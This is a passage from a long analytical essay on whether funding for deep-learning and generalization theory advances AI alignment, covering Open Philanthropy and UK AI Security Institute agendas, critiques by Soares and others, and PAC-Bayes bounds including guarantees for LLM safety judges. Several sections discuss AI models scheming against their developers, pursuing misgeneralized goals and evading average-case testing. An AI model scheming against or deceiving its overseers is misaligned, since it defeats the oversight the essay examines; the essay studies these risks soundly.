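The starred area is close to alignment-specific theory, since Hilton has also argued for the Alignment Research Center's agenda. But Open Philanthropy put a dagger on the area that included foundational research into agency, the subject of agent foundations. It wrote that progress there had been extremely difficult and disconnected from real AI systems, and that the area's intellectual appeal was out of proportion to its tractability. So in 2025 Open Philanthropy ranked learning theory below one kind of alignment-specific theory and above another.

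Training-data attribution isn't among the 21 headings, and the guide never mentions it or influence functions. A few of the listed projects concern training data, such as changing a model's dataset so that it can't reason about scheming without writing the reasoning down. But someone who wanted to trace a model's behaviour to particular documents would have had to fit the proposal under another heading.

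### The UK institute's agenda

In a section on data, AISI asks whether researchers can find the smallest set of training examples whose removal would suppress a harmful ability. It names influence functions, an attribution method, as a way to connect examples with behaviour, and argues that data are the most accessible lever developers have.

The agenda has eight sections, arranged by how learning can go wrong. The section on training dynamics contains the most ambitious hope. If researchers could forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, or which schedule of training steps would lead to harmful behaviour, they could intervene before anyone was harmed and before the developer had paid for the whole training run. AISI says that without such a theory, developers are building powerful AI by trial and error and hoping for the best.

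AISI acknowledges that this is far off. It describes most current explanations of out-of-distribution failures in language models as "post-hoc stories". One such failure is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. AISI wants quantitative theories that could have predicted such failures, and asks for the simplest toy setting in which a failure of this kind is the most probable result of training. This request is modest and sensible, because a theory that can't predict failure in a toy setting is unlikely to predict it in a large language model.

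Some questions on AISI's agenda could come from any machine-learning department, such as why certain batch sizes work better than others and what momentum does in modern training methods. AISI asks them because theorists' models leave out many such details of practice, and it wants either an explanation of each detail or reasonable assurance that it doesn't matter. AISI also puts agent foundations inside learning theory. It wants guarantees, for example, about learning agents that could run on today's largest computers, whereas earlier proofs dealt with idealized reasoners. So in AISI's view, agent foundations and the study of neural networks can belong to a single research programme.

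### Learning mechanics and what it claims for safety

In April 2026, fourteen researchers, including Daniel Kunin, the 2022 Open Philanthropy fellow, argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging. The paper proposes that learning mechanics should follow a network's parameters through training much as classical mechanics follows moving bodies. Because nobody can usefully track billions of parameters one by one, it would describe coarse totals and averages. It would also aim to predict average behaviour accurately rather than guarantee what happens in the worst case.

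The paper offers five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they remove every nonlinear step from a deep network, what remains is a product of matrices, and training picks up the strongest patterns linking inputs to outputs before the weaker ones. More realistic networks also tend to learn simple functions first.
- Networks become simpler in the limit of infinite size. As layers grow wider, training takes one of two forms, depending on how the output is scaled. In "lazy" training the network's internal representations barely change, while in "rich" training they adapt to the data.
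- Some coarse measurements obey simple laws. For example, loss on test data falls as a power of the network's size, of the amount of data and of the computing power used in training.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings. With a scaling rule called µP, engineers can tune the size of the training steps on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one.
- Different systems end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

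One success of learning theory is its explanation of a surprising regularity in training. When a network trains on its whole dataset at every step, with step size η, the sharpest curvature of its loss usually rises to about 2/η and stays there. On a parabola with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so once λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. A real network's loss isn't a parabola, and the growing oscillation pushes the parameters towards regions with lower curvature. Predictions based on this explanation closely match experiments, but they don't directly cover what a network will do on unfamiliar inputs.

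*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* makes modest claims about safety. It lists "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among the goals of learning mechanics. It argues that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter for oversight and control. It also says learning mechanics should help interpretability by explaining how a network's internal mechanisms form and by testing the field's working assumptions, such as the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in a network's internal activity. Finally, it says that a theory humans can understand would give people a start on overseeing AI systems.

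The paper doesn't claim that learning mechanics will predict misalignment. It adds a psychology of deep learning, which covers a model's goals, to its comparison with physics and biology, and says learning mechanics is the level farthest from that psychology. None of its ten open problems mentions goals, deception or out-of-distribution behaviour. The most relevant problem is whether networks minimize some precise measure of complexity. If they do, theorists who could calculate that measure might be able to say in advance that "go right" is simpler than "get the coin".

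The emphasis on averages is a more serious difficulty. The argument from scale was about behaviour too rare for testing to find, but a theory could predict a model's average loss to several decimal places and still fail to predict a disaster that happens once in a billion prompts. AISI similarly says that safety arguments based on average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into a rare but unsafe state. Learning mechanics might still help with failures like CoinRun's, where the wrong behaviour was typical once the coin had moved.

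### A sceptical review

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes almost universal pessimism about deep learning theory. According to the reviewer, the independent AI safety groups gave up on such a theory long ago, except for "maybe 3-4 research groups". This is one person's impression, but if it's right, the people most worried about AI risk were mostly not asking for the research that Open Philanthropy funded for their benefit.

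The reviewer thought the paper argued more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be useful or broad. In the reviewer's view, learning mechanics has mainly explained things experimenters already knew. µP is the main exception, but the reviewer thought engineers could have found it by experiment or with simple toy models. Imbue, the company that funded the retreat where the paper began, says in a post also called *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that developers now use µP to train large language models. The reviewer and Imbue can both be right, and µP is in any case a tool for training models efficiently.

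The objection about scope matters more for alignment. *Quick Paper Review* points out that learning mechanics has no hope of working out which algorithms a particular network has learned, so it couldn't be used to audit one. That is a fair criticism if the goal is to certify a finished model, but it has less force against the argument from inductive biases, where the goal is to choose a training method that makes bad outcomes unlikely.

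A commenter on the review saw sophisticated theory's failure to explain much about leading models as evidence that researchers should study data instead. The reviewer replied that, by the no-free-lunch theorem, the learning method matters too, since a rock doesn't generalize no matter how much data it gets. The reviewer also doubted that a theory of data would be any more useful in practice.

### Would the theory arrive in time?

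A correct theory won't help alignment if it comes too late. Open Philanthropy admitted in a footnote to the 2025 call that fundamental research often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques. It said the research might still arrive in time if AI systems take many years to become dangerously superhuman, society deliberately slows AI development, or increasingly powerful AI assistants automate the research.

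In April 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* predicted that learning mechanics could solve its ten open problems in the next decade, or by about 2036, but that building up to large language models would take considerable time. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, or by about 2035, and that AI might be able to automate most knowledge work in a few years. If both forecasts are right, theorists would be finishing the groundwork at about the time they needed the complete theory.

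The hope for a slow approach therefore depends on a long gap between human-level and superhuman AI. But according to the same call, human-level systems could do AI research themselves and might push capabilities far beyond human level. If that happens quickly, the gap will be short. A deliberate slowdown would help, but theorists can't plan on one.

Automation is the only one of the three replies that works if AI progress stays fast. But as argued earlier, people may have reason to distrust what a capable AI tells them. Formal proofs partly solve this, because a computer can check every step regardless of who wrote it. The computer can't check whether a theorem's assumptions hold for a real network, though, and Open Philanthropy required human theorists to show that they do. One of the unresolved conceptual questions Open Philanthropy listed was under what conditions people could verify alignment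 research done by AIs.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* predicts that the breakthroughs will come from human scientists working with AI, and that experts will remain involved. *Quick Paper Review* found this the weakest of the paper's replies to sceptics, largely because the reviewer doubted that present theory is useful. The funder has since backed automation through its grant to Resolution, but that grant is for automating alignment theory.

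## The objections that it was ordinary science renamed, or the wrong theory

Someone could agree that misalignment is partly a failure of generalization and still object to the grants. The relabelling objection is that the researchers would have done the same work without calling it alignment. The wrong-theory objection is that a theory of how networks learn from data misses the dangerous part of the problem, so it hardly matters whether the grants changed the researchers' work.

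### What would count as relabelling

Physicists and computer scientists were already trying to explain why neural networks generalize when Open Philanthropy started funding some of them. A critic can say that they then wrote the papers they would have written anyway and sent them to the same conferences, and that "alignment" was only the funder's label for the work.

This could be true without anyone having been dishonest. In 2025, Open Philanthropy offered to fund work on the gaps in classical learning theory, work that it admitted wasn't directly about AI risk, so a theorist could have taken up the offer and carried on exactly as before. Academic publishing also makes relabelling easier. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* warns newcomers about the pressure to tack an engineering benefit onto a scientific paper to make it look timely, and a paragraph on AI risk is surely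 no harder to add.

Checking this objection requires a definition of relabeling. A reasonable one is that a grant merely relabels research if the group's question, method and test of success all stay the same, even if its papers have a new first paragraph. For example, a theorist might study how a classifier's error on ordinary test images falls as the network gets wider. With the grant, she might start asking which of two rules a network will learn when both fit the training images perfectly. She might plant coincidences in the training data, much as the CoinRun researchers did, or judge her theory by whether it predicts which rule the network follows on images where the two disagree. Any of these would be a real change to her research.

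Some new tests would still have little to do with alignment. In its 2025 guide's section on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its developers' rules), Open Philanthropy asked for "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal it shouldn't have. It expected incompetent failures, such as misunderstandings, to go away as developers made their models more capable. Likewise, if a theorist's new test only measures mistakes that a generally better model wouldn't make, people doing ordinary machine-learning research are already working on those mistakes.

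A group could also meet the definition of relabelling and still have used the money well, for example by hiring two more students and doing the same work faster than it would have without the grant.

### How grantees describe their aims

A critic might cite Chris Maddison's web pages at the University of Toronto as evidence. On an older version, he writes that he develops machine-learning algorithms with the long-term goal of advancing applications in the natural sciences. On the current one, he writes that he wants to find out how patterns in real-world data affect which abilities AI systems develop in training, and to build AI for medicine and biology that can learn from little data. Neither page mentions alignment or safety, and both list the same three machine-learning conferences as the places where he mostly publishes.

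This is weaker evidence than it looks. Both pages mention the success of large language models, so Maddison probably wrote them well after the December 2020 grant, and they can't show whether his questions changed after he got it. The question of how data shape capabilities is also close to what the UK's AI Security Institute wants theorists to explain. The pages do suggest that he doesn't now describe alignment as his main aim, whatever he did with the grant.

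The conferences are even weaker evidence, because a researcher can belong to both fields. Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, studies the foundations of machine learning and also works on alignment and safety at OpenAI. *The role of academia in AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats publication as an advantage because writing papers gives safety researchers the tight feedback they need. It also suggests that the vagueness of AI safety problems may be keeping very good researchers away. If that's right, a funder should hope for ordinary conference papers on well-defined pieces of the problem.

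The relabelling objection is strongest against the Toronto and Cambridge grants, whose one-sentence descriptions would fit the work almost any machine-learning group was already doing. The National Science Foundation's programme is least open to it, because its rules excluded proposals without a focus on safety.

### Judging research by its effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose a standard that doesn't depend on labels or motives. Hendrycks held one of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships at the time. They start from the point that a more intelligent model avoids some accidents but can also do more damage. Scores on safety tests often rise just because models have improved in general, so a higher score doesn't show that a researcher has made anyone safer than they would have been anyway.

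They therefore ask researchers to measure two things. One is how much a method improves a safety measure, such as the detection of anomalous inputs. The other is how much it improves a stand-in for general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images for testing image recognition. One way to write the comparison is

gain over ordinary progress = ΔS − b·ΔC

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in capability, and b is how much the safety score usually rises with each point of capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is one half. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 points of anomaly detection gains nothing over ordinary progress. One that adds 2 points of detection and leaves accuracy alone gains 2 points. Hendrycks and Mazeika show with anomaly detectors that the second kind of improvement is possible.

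Learning theory scores badly on this standard when it produces tools for training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* lists faster convergence and better performance for the same computing budget among its practical goals, both gains in capability. But most theoretical papers change neither number when they appear. An explanation of why a network prefers simple functions has no ΔS until someone turns it into a method, so the test is of little use for judging most of what the grants funded.

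Elsewhere in the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika are more lenient, calling it simplistic to require all work to show that it reduces risk directly. They write that engineers who study accidents in complex systems have moved away from looking for a single root cause, because safety also depends on indirect factors such as the attitudes of the people who build the system or the cost of adding a safety feature. A defender of the university grants could claim some of these indirect benefits, but so could almost anyone who talks to AI developers, and by this standard alone most machine learning work would qualify as safety research.

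Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that anyone can sort research by its effects. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he points out that great discoveries tend to be useful in several fields, as when Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles covering all of life. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Ngo prefers to sort research by its content. He favours work on a model's worst behaviour, and work that tries to understand the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

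Ngo wants more science of deep learning, but he thinks "trying to scientifically understand deep learning" is too broad a criterion. He expects most research on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters, to help people design better optimizers rather than understand the resulting models. The explanation of why curvature settles near 2/η fits that description so far, since *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* still lists as open how that curvature affects what the network learns and why controlling it sometimes improves generalization. Daniel Kunin's fellowship project was aimed at the step Ngo thinks is usually missing, because it tried to connect the movements of gradient descent with the biases of the finished network.

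### Safety research without the name

The best-known reply to the relabelling objection is to accept that much of this work is ordinary science and deny that this is a problem. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argues that academics do a lot of useful safety research without calling it that. Some capabilities research overlaps with short-term safety, some short-term safety research overlaps with the long-term problem, and academia is so large that even a small overlap adds up. He estimates the relevant share of academic AI research as

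SR = C × CS × SL + S × SL

where C is the share of research on capabilities, CS is the fraction of that which also helps short-term safety, S is the share on short-term safety itself, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that helps in the long term. He multiplies SR by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he puts at 84,000 to 103,000. He then treats each unit of their relevant work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the long-term problem.

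The formula simplifies to SL × (C × CS + S), so the answer is proportional to SL. Suppose, for illustration, that C is 80%, CS and S are both 5%, and there are 90,000 researchers. If SL is 10%, the formula gives 810 relevant researchers, or 162 after the discount. If SL is 1%, the discounted figure is about 16. Leech mentions a review of the field's work in 2019 that included about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism movement. Whether academia contributes more than the dedicated researchers or much less therefore depends on SL, which the two sides disagree about.

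Leech is confident that academia makes a notable contribution but has little confidence in his estimates. He says academic work would have almost no relevance if short-term and long-term safety were really separate problems. He also wonders how often scientists solve a problem they weren't trying to solve, and concedes that aiming directly at the problem may matter a great deal. He notes that he was a PhD student himself.

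In the comments, a reader called Buck gave Leech's view of the relative contributions about a 30% chance of being roughly right. Buck thought that alignment probably needs "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else wouldn't help much with the core problems. He guessed that the effective altruism side did about 70% of the work by value, which implies a much bigger discount than 80%. He also pointed out that Leech's nine academic contributions came from about two decades, and named two by the dedicated community from 2019 alone that seemed more significant to him.

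Even if Leech is right, his argument gives Open Philanthropy only limited support. It supports the view that ordinary learning theory can be useful for alignment, but by pointing out how much of that work happens without money from people worried about AI risk. The more unlabelled work there is, the less obvious it is that a small grant adds to it. Leech's list of influential researchers who supported AI safety, often only verbally, included David McAllester two years before he received an Open Philanthropy award. The award can't have created his sympathy for the subject, though it may have paid for a project he wouldn't otherwise have had time for.

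### The wrong-theory objection

In the standard setting of learning theory, a network f receives inputs x from a fixed distribution P, and the theorist tries to predict its expected loss, E[ℓ(f(x))]. The network's answers don't affect which inputs come next, but an AI agent's actions do, so for an agent, P depends on f. And if the agent is scheming, its developers can learn very little from its average score in testing. Theorists have studied agents, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* leaves open whether solvable models of learning can be usefully applied to reinforcement learning.

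Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, gives the more radical version of the objection. Soares, who works at MIRI, expects AI systems to become generally capable rather abruptly, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks their new abilities will carry over to unfamiliar situations much better than the goals their developers tried to give them, and that many properties that held before the turn will no longer hold afterward. He usually compares this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced a species that invented birth control.

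The part of Soares's argument most relevant to learning theory is his claim that many of an AI system's gains in ability will come from something other than gradient descent, much as modern humans owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than to their genes. He is answering the hope that each step of gradient descent makes a system slightly more capable and slightly more aligned, so that a developer with a good enough measure of success could simply keep training. If he's right, a theory could describe perfectly how a network's parameters change during training and still miss the period when the system becomes dangerous.

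Soares illustrates the difficulty with an AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easier to define than human values because it is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Soares says nobody has any idea how to train a system that would keep even this goal after its capabilities grew rapidly. His example is a demanding but fair test for a theory of inductive biases, which would have to specify what kind of training, if any, produces a goal that lasts.

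Soares complains about researchers who study "some local phenomenon of modern systems" and call it alignment. At worst, he writes, newcomers end up doing "capabilities work with a thin veneer of alignment research". He wasn't writing about Open Philanthropy's university grants, and he endorses interpretability research, which several of the grantees were doing. But someone who shares his view would probably say the same of most learning theory.

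### Replies to the wrong-theory objection

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* replies to critics who think theories of parameters and gradients are too low-level to explain what a model does. It agrees that high-level behaviour matters, but argues that the right basic concepts make applied questions easier to ask. Physicians can use X-rays to examine a broken leg because physicists worked out electromagnetism, although no physicist derived the injury from Maxwell's equations. On this view, learning mechanics would help interpretability researchers, who would then study models' goals.

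The theorists also have evidence against the charge that they study phenomena particular to today's networks. Networks with different architectures, training data and random starting points often develop similar internal representations, and as language models improve, their representations become more like those of vision models. If this continues, a theory developed for today's networks might apply to later ones. But the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity, as the theorists acknowledge. The networks compared were also trained by broadly similar methods, so their similarity isn't evidence about systems that gain their abilities in other ways.

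In its 2025 guide, Open Philanthropy partly anticipated the point about culture and textbooks. It asked theorists to estimate the likelihood of scheming separately for initial training on large amounts of data, later training that shapes behaviour, and work on a task after training, when the model learns from the material it is given while its parameters stay fixed. A theory that covered all three would answer part of Soares's objection, but learning mechanics, as its proponents describe it, mostly covers training.

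Other replies dispute the assumption that an AI would work against its overseers. According to a summary of Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope thinks machine learning is unlike computer security, where engineers must assume that someone is attacking the system. A model may face hostile users after deployment, but the training process has no comparable adversary, and models themselves don't seek to be jailbroken. If so, average-case theory suits alignment better than its critics say. But a scheming model would be an adversary inside the training process, so Pope's reply works only if scheming is unlikely, which a theory of inductive biases is meant to determine.

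Soares's position is hard to test. He says it predicts little advance evidence beyond what people already have, so good behaviour in current language models wouldn't count heavily against it. That doesn't make him wrong, but it means no result a learning theorist could publish about today's networks is likely to persuade him, and a funder who wants to see progress along the way has some reason to look elsewhere.

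### What each kind of theory has delivered

If learning theory is to replace alignment-specific theory, it should do at least as well on the questions that alignment researchers ask.

| Question | Learning theory | Alignment-specific theory |
|---|---|---|
| What is a goal, and does this network have one? | No definition of a goal; even the bias towards simple functions lacks a precise general description | Formal models of ideal agents, but no accepted way to find a goal in a trained network |
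| How likely is a rare disaster? | Predictions of average loss, in which rare events barely register | A precise statement of the problem, and methods that did worse than targeted sampling |
| What will this training run produce? | Forecasts of loss from smaller runs, and step sizes that carry over to larger networks | Arguments about scheming that, according to Open Philanthropy, lack strong theoretical underpinnings |

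Learning theory has its best results on the question about training runs, but even these are limited. Under scaling laws, the reducible part of the loss falls roughly as N^(−α), where N is the size of the network. With α = 0.1, for example, a network ten times as large would have about 21% less of this loss. Engineers find α by fitting a curve to smaller runs. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, no theory can yet predict such exponents in advance across realistic settings. The paper also says that the mathematics behind µP, the rule for reusing step sizes, describes the limit of very wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at practical widths.

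These are also forecasts of loss, and two networks with the same loss can have different goals. An engineer could have predicted the CoinRun agent's training score accurately without knowing whether the agent had learned to seek the coin.

The question about rare disasters is harder for both kinds of theory. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so a failure rate of one in a billion is nine nines. A million random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence in only about five and a half. Neither kind of theory has closed that gap for a large language model, though Wu and Hilton's work defines what closing it would mean.

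Alignment-specific theory has a poor record on real networks, and some of the people most sympathetic to it say so. Soares wrote in 2022 that at the previous decade's rate of progress, he would expect research like that of MIRI's theorists to take about a century to understand minds well enough to align them. He added that early breakthroughs might speed things up, or that fifty people might do better than the three to six then working on it. Open Philanthropy attributes the slow progress partly to the subject, since much of the research concerns powerful systems that don't exist yet. That is a good reason for the lack of experiments, but the theory still needs experimental support.

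Stuart Armstrong, who spent many years on theoretical alignment research, moved towards experiments for this reason. In an email quoted by Soares, he says that philosophy, mathematics and modelling had been useful for his problem but had, perhaps temporarily, reached their limits. His group published a small test using pictures of faces with words written on them. The expression and the word always matched in the labelled pictures, but not in all the unlabelled ones. As in CoinRun, either feature could explain the labels, and a good algorithm should notice this and keep both possibilities open. Soares thought such ideas were worth implementing but shallow, since they don't explain how to make a highly capable system pursue the feature its designers choose. His colleague Rob Bensinger compared the difference between making an image classifier cautious and making a powerful AI safe to the difference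 between building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator.

The two kinds of theory are also less separate than the table suggests. Leech's nine academic contributions include AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent from 2000, and Gödel machines, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Both look like agent foundations. So alignment-specific theory has sometimes drawn on ordinary academic research, though these examples aren't theories of neural networks.

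On this record, learning theory answers different questions from alignment-specific theory, so it isn't a direct substitute, but it answers them rather better for networks that people actually use. Alignment-specific theory hasn't answered its own questions for those networks, so a funder who chose learning theory in 2020 wasn't giving up a working alternative.

### Where the disagreement lies

People who disagree about the grants mostly disagree about four things:

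- *Reach beyond the training data.* Learning theory would be much more relevant to alignment if it could predict what a network does when the intended rule and a stand-in come apart. If it can only predict performance on data like the training data, the wrong-theory objection is largely right.
- *Bearing on scheming.* A useful theory would say which training methods make scheming more or less likely, and by roughly how much. Soares would still ask whether the answer survives a jump in capability.
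- *Usefulness of attribution.* Methods that trace an output to training examples could help developers without a full theory of learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* already counts some of them among the practical uses of theory. They would have to be accurate enough on large models for a developer to change the data and get the expected result.
- *Additionality.* Scientific success alone can't show what the same groups would have done without Open Philanthropy's money.

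## Whether generalization theory can predict behaviour outside the training data

For decades, learning theorists have tried to prove that a model with few errors on its training examples will make few errors on new ones. A developer would want such a guarantee before deploying a model, but most of these results, known as generalization bounds, are too loose to be informative about a large neural network. Nearly all of them also assume that the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Theorists have made real progress on tightening the bounds but much less on relaxing this assumption, which is the problem that matters for CoinRun and for scheming.

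### The simplest bound

Suppose a learning method chooses from a finite set H of models, using n independent examples from one distribution. A model's training error is the fraction of those examples that it gets wrong. Its true error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same distribution wrong. For a single model picked in advance, the training error works like an opinion poll, and a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the poll is too optimistic by more than t:

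P(true error − training error > t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Training picks the model after seeing the examples, though, so it may pick one that was merely lucky. The cautious remedy is to make sure that no model in H was lucky. The chance that at least one of them was is no more than the sum of the individual chances, |H|·e^(−2nt²), where |H| is the number of models. Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in H satisfies

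true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A network with one million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible parameter settings, so ln|H| is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the last term of the bound is about 13.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about it, and theorists call such a bound vacuous.

Suppose a scheme fixed before training can compress the trained network into a file of 10,000 bits. There are only 2^10,000 such files, so the term falls to about 0.24. If the compressed network makes no training errors, its true error is at most 24%, with 95% confidence. The term drops below 1 only if the file is smaller than about 173,000 bits, or roughly a sixth of a bit per parameter.

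A developer who only wants to know the error rate can estimate it more easily by testing the finished model on 10,000 examples kept out of training. Because this tests a single model on examples that didn't influence it, the sampling-error term is about 0.012. Bounds calculated from the training data are therefore most useful when labelled examples are too scarce to hold back, or when someone wants to know why a network generalizes and not just whether it does.

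### Networks that fit random labels

The classical explanation was that a learning method generalizes because its set of models is limited. If no model in the set can fit noise, one that fits the training data must have captured a real pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They trained standard networks on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. In the runs below, they switched off the usual techniques for preventing memorization.

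| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

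Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Training accuracy hardly changed. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones.

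The classical story can't accommodate this. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if the networks were effectively choosing from a simple set of models, the gap between training and true error would have to be small, so hopeless labels would have produced a high training error. One standard measure of a set's flexibility, Rademacher complexity, is almost a description of the experiment. For labels of +1 or −1, it is

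R(H) = E[max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)]

where the σᵢ are random labels and h(xᵢ) is the model's answer on input xᵢ. A set that can match any random labelling scores 1, which makes the resulting bound vacuous. Zhang and colleagues expect a value of about 1 for many neural networks.

Cropping the training images and penalizing large parameters raised Small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so these techniques help but aren't the main reason that it generalizes. The plain network had slightly more parameters than Small Inception and the same perfect training accuracy, but it did far worse on new images. Any theory based only on the number of parameters and the training error must give these two networks about the same guarantee.

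### PAC-Bayes bounds

One way out is to let the guarantee depend on which model training actually found. David McAllester, who later received an Open Philanthropy award, originated the PAC-Bayes bounds that do this in the late 1990s. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and δ is the "probably".) Before seeing any data, the theorist spreads a total probability of 1 over the models in H. This is the prior, P. In the simplest version, which Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use as their starting point, the bound for a model h becomes

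true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A prior that treats all models equally has P(h) = 1/|H|, which reproduces the first bound. A prior can also favour models with short descriptions, for example by making P(h) proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the length of the model's compressed file in bits. A network with a million parameters then gets a strong guarantee if training finds a model with a short description, and a weak one otherwise. McAllester's general version covers a model drawn at random from a distribution, and replaces ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far that distribution is from the prior.

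This bound handles random labels correctly. The description of a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten classes must include those labels, which take up about 166,000 bits because they can't be compressed. With n = 50,000, the extra term is then at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A network that has learned to recognize horses may have a much shorter description.

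Finding the short description is difficult. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy got the first non-vacuous bound for a modern kind of neural network by searching for the distribution over parameters that minimized a PAC-Bayes bound. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a compression method from 2022 gave an error estimate of 40.9% for an image classifier on ImageNet. That is far too high to be a useful guarantee, though it is well below the 99.9% error rate of guessing at random among 1,000 classes.

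Priors matter even when a developer leaves a language model unchanged and only searches for the best 20-token prompt, because there are still about 10⁹⁴ prompts to choose from. With 100 labelled examples and all prompts treated equally, the extra term is about 1.05. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) therefore uses more informative priors, which can tighten the bound if they capture something about the task.

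### The best results for language models

Theorists now have two ways of applying these bounds to language models. The first is to compress the whole model. Finzi and colleagues studied models trained with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. They measured loss in nats per token, where a loss of x is as bad as guessing among eˣ equally likely tokens. In a typical case they work through, the training loss is about 2, the bound's extra terms add about 1.8, and pure guessing would give about 11. On its training text, the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 7 tokens, and the bound guarantees that on new text it will do no worse than someone choosing among 45, out of a vocabulary of 50,000.

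*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by recording the choices made in training a model instead of storing its parameters. A student model repeatedly generates candidate training examples, and a better-trained teacher model selects which ones the student should learn from. Anyone with the starting model and the list of selections can rebuild the student exactly, and the list is short when the student's predictions already agree with the teacher's. The description takes around one bit per parameter for models trained at the ratio above, and the resulting guarantee is stronger than four-bit storage would give even if that storage lost no accuracy.

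The method also gave larger models shorter descriptions than smaller models with equal loss, which no one would expect from counting parameters. The guarantee improved as models and data grew together, and it correctly got worse when a model trained on the same text many times and began to memorize it. The guarantee covers the student, but not the teacher or any model a company has already trained. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge funding from the US National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA, among others, and don't mention Open Philanthropy.

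The second way is to treat an existing model as given and compress only the changes made by later training. This is much easier, because a prior can include a model that existed before the new data did. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied it to reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers, for instance by running the model's code against tests. They let an unrestricted teacher learn the task, then trained a student whose changes took up, on average, about one 14,800th as much space. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the accuracy they measured, in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The price was that the students kept only 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. (Daniel Kang is on Open Philanthropy's list of awards from its 2021 call, which doesn't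 show that the award paid for this.)

The result closest to alignment is in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026). The judges are language models that read another model's prompts and answers and decide whether they are safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner adapted five existing safety filters to four sets of labelled examples and proved bounds on how often each adapted judge would be wrong. In one configuration, they described the entire adaptation of an eight-billion-parameter filter in 80 bits. In the simple formula, 80 bits and 10,000 labelled examples give an extra term of about 0.05, compared with 13.6 for the million-parameter network.

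These guarantees depend on the original model being independent of the examples. If some of the labelled prompts had been in the filter's earlier training data, the 80 bits would understate what the filter had learned from them, and the proof would no longer apply. This overlap is hard to rule out when the model was trained on much of the internet and the examples come from a public benchmark.

### Doubts about uniform convergence

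A tight bound on a model's test error doesn't necessarily explain why the model generalizes. The simplest kind of bound uses uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training and test error for every model in a set at once. After the random-label experiments, theorists hoped to save this approach by shrinking the set to the models that gradient descent finds. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) showed that in some cases even the smallest reasonable set is too big to give a useful bound.

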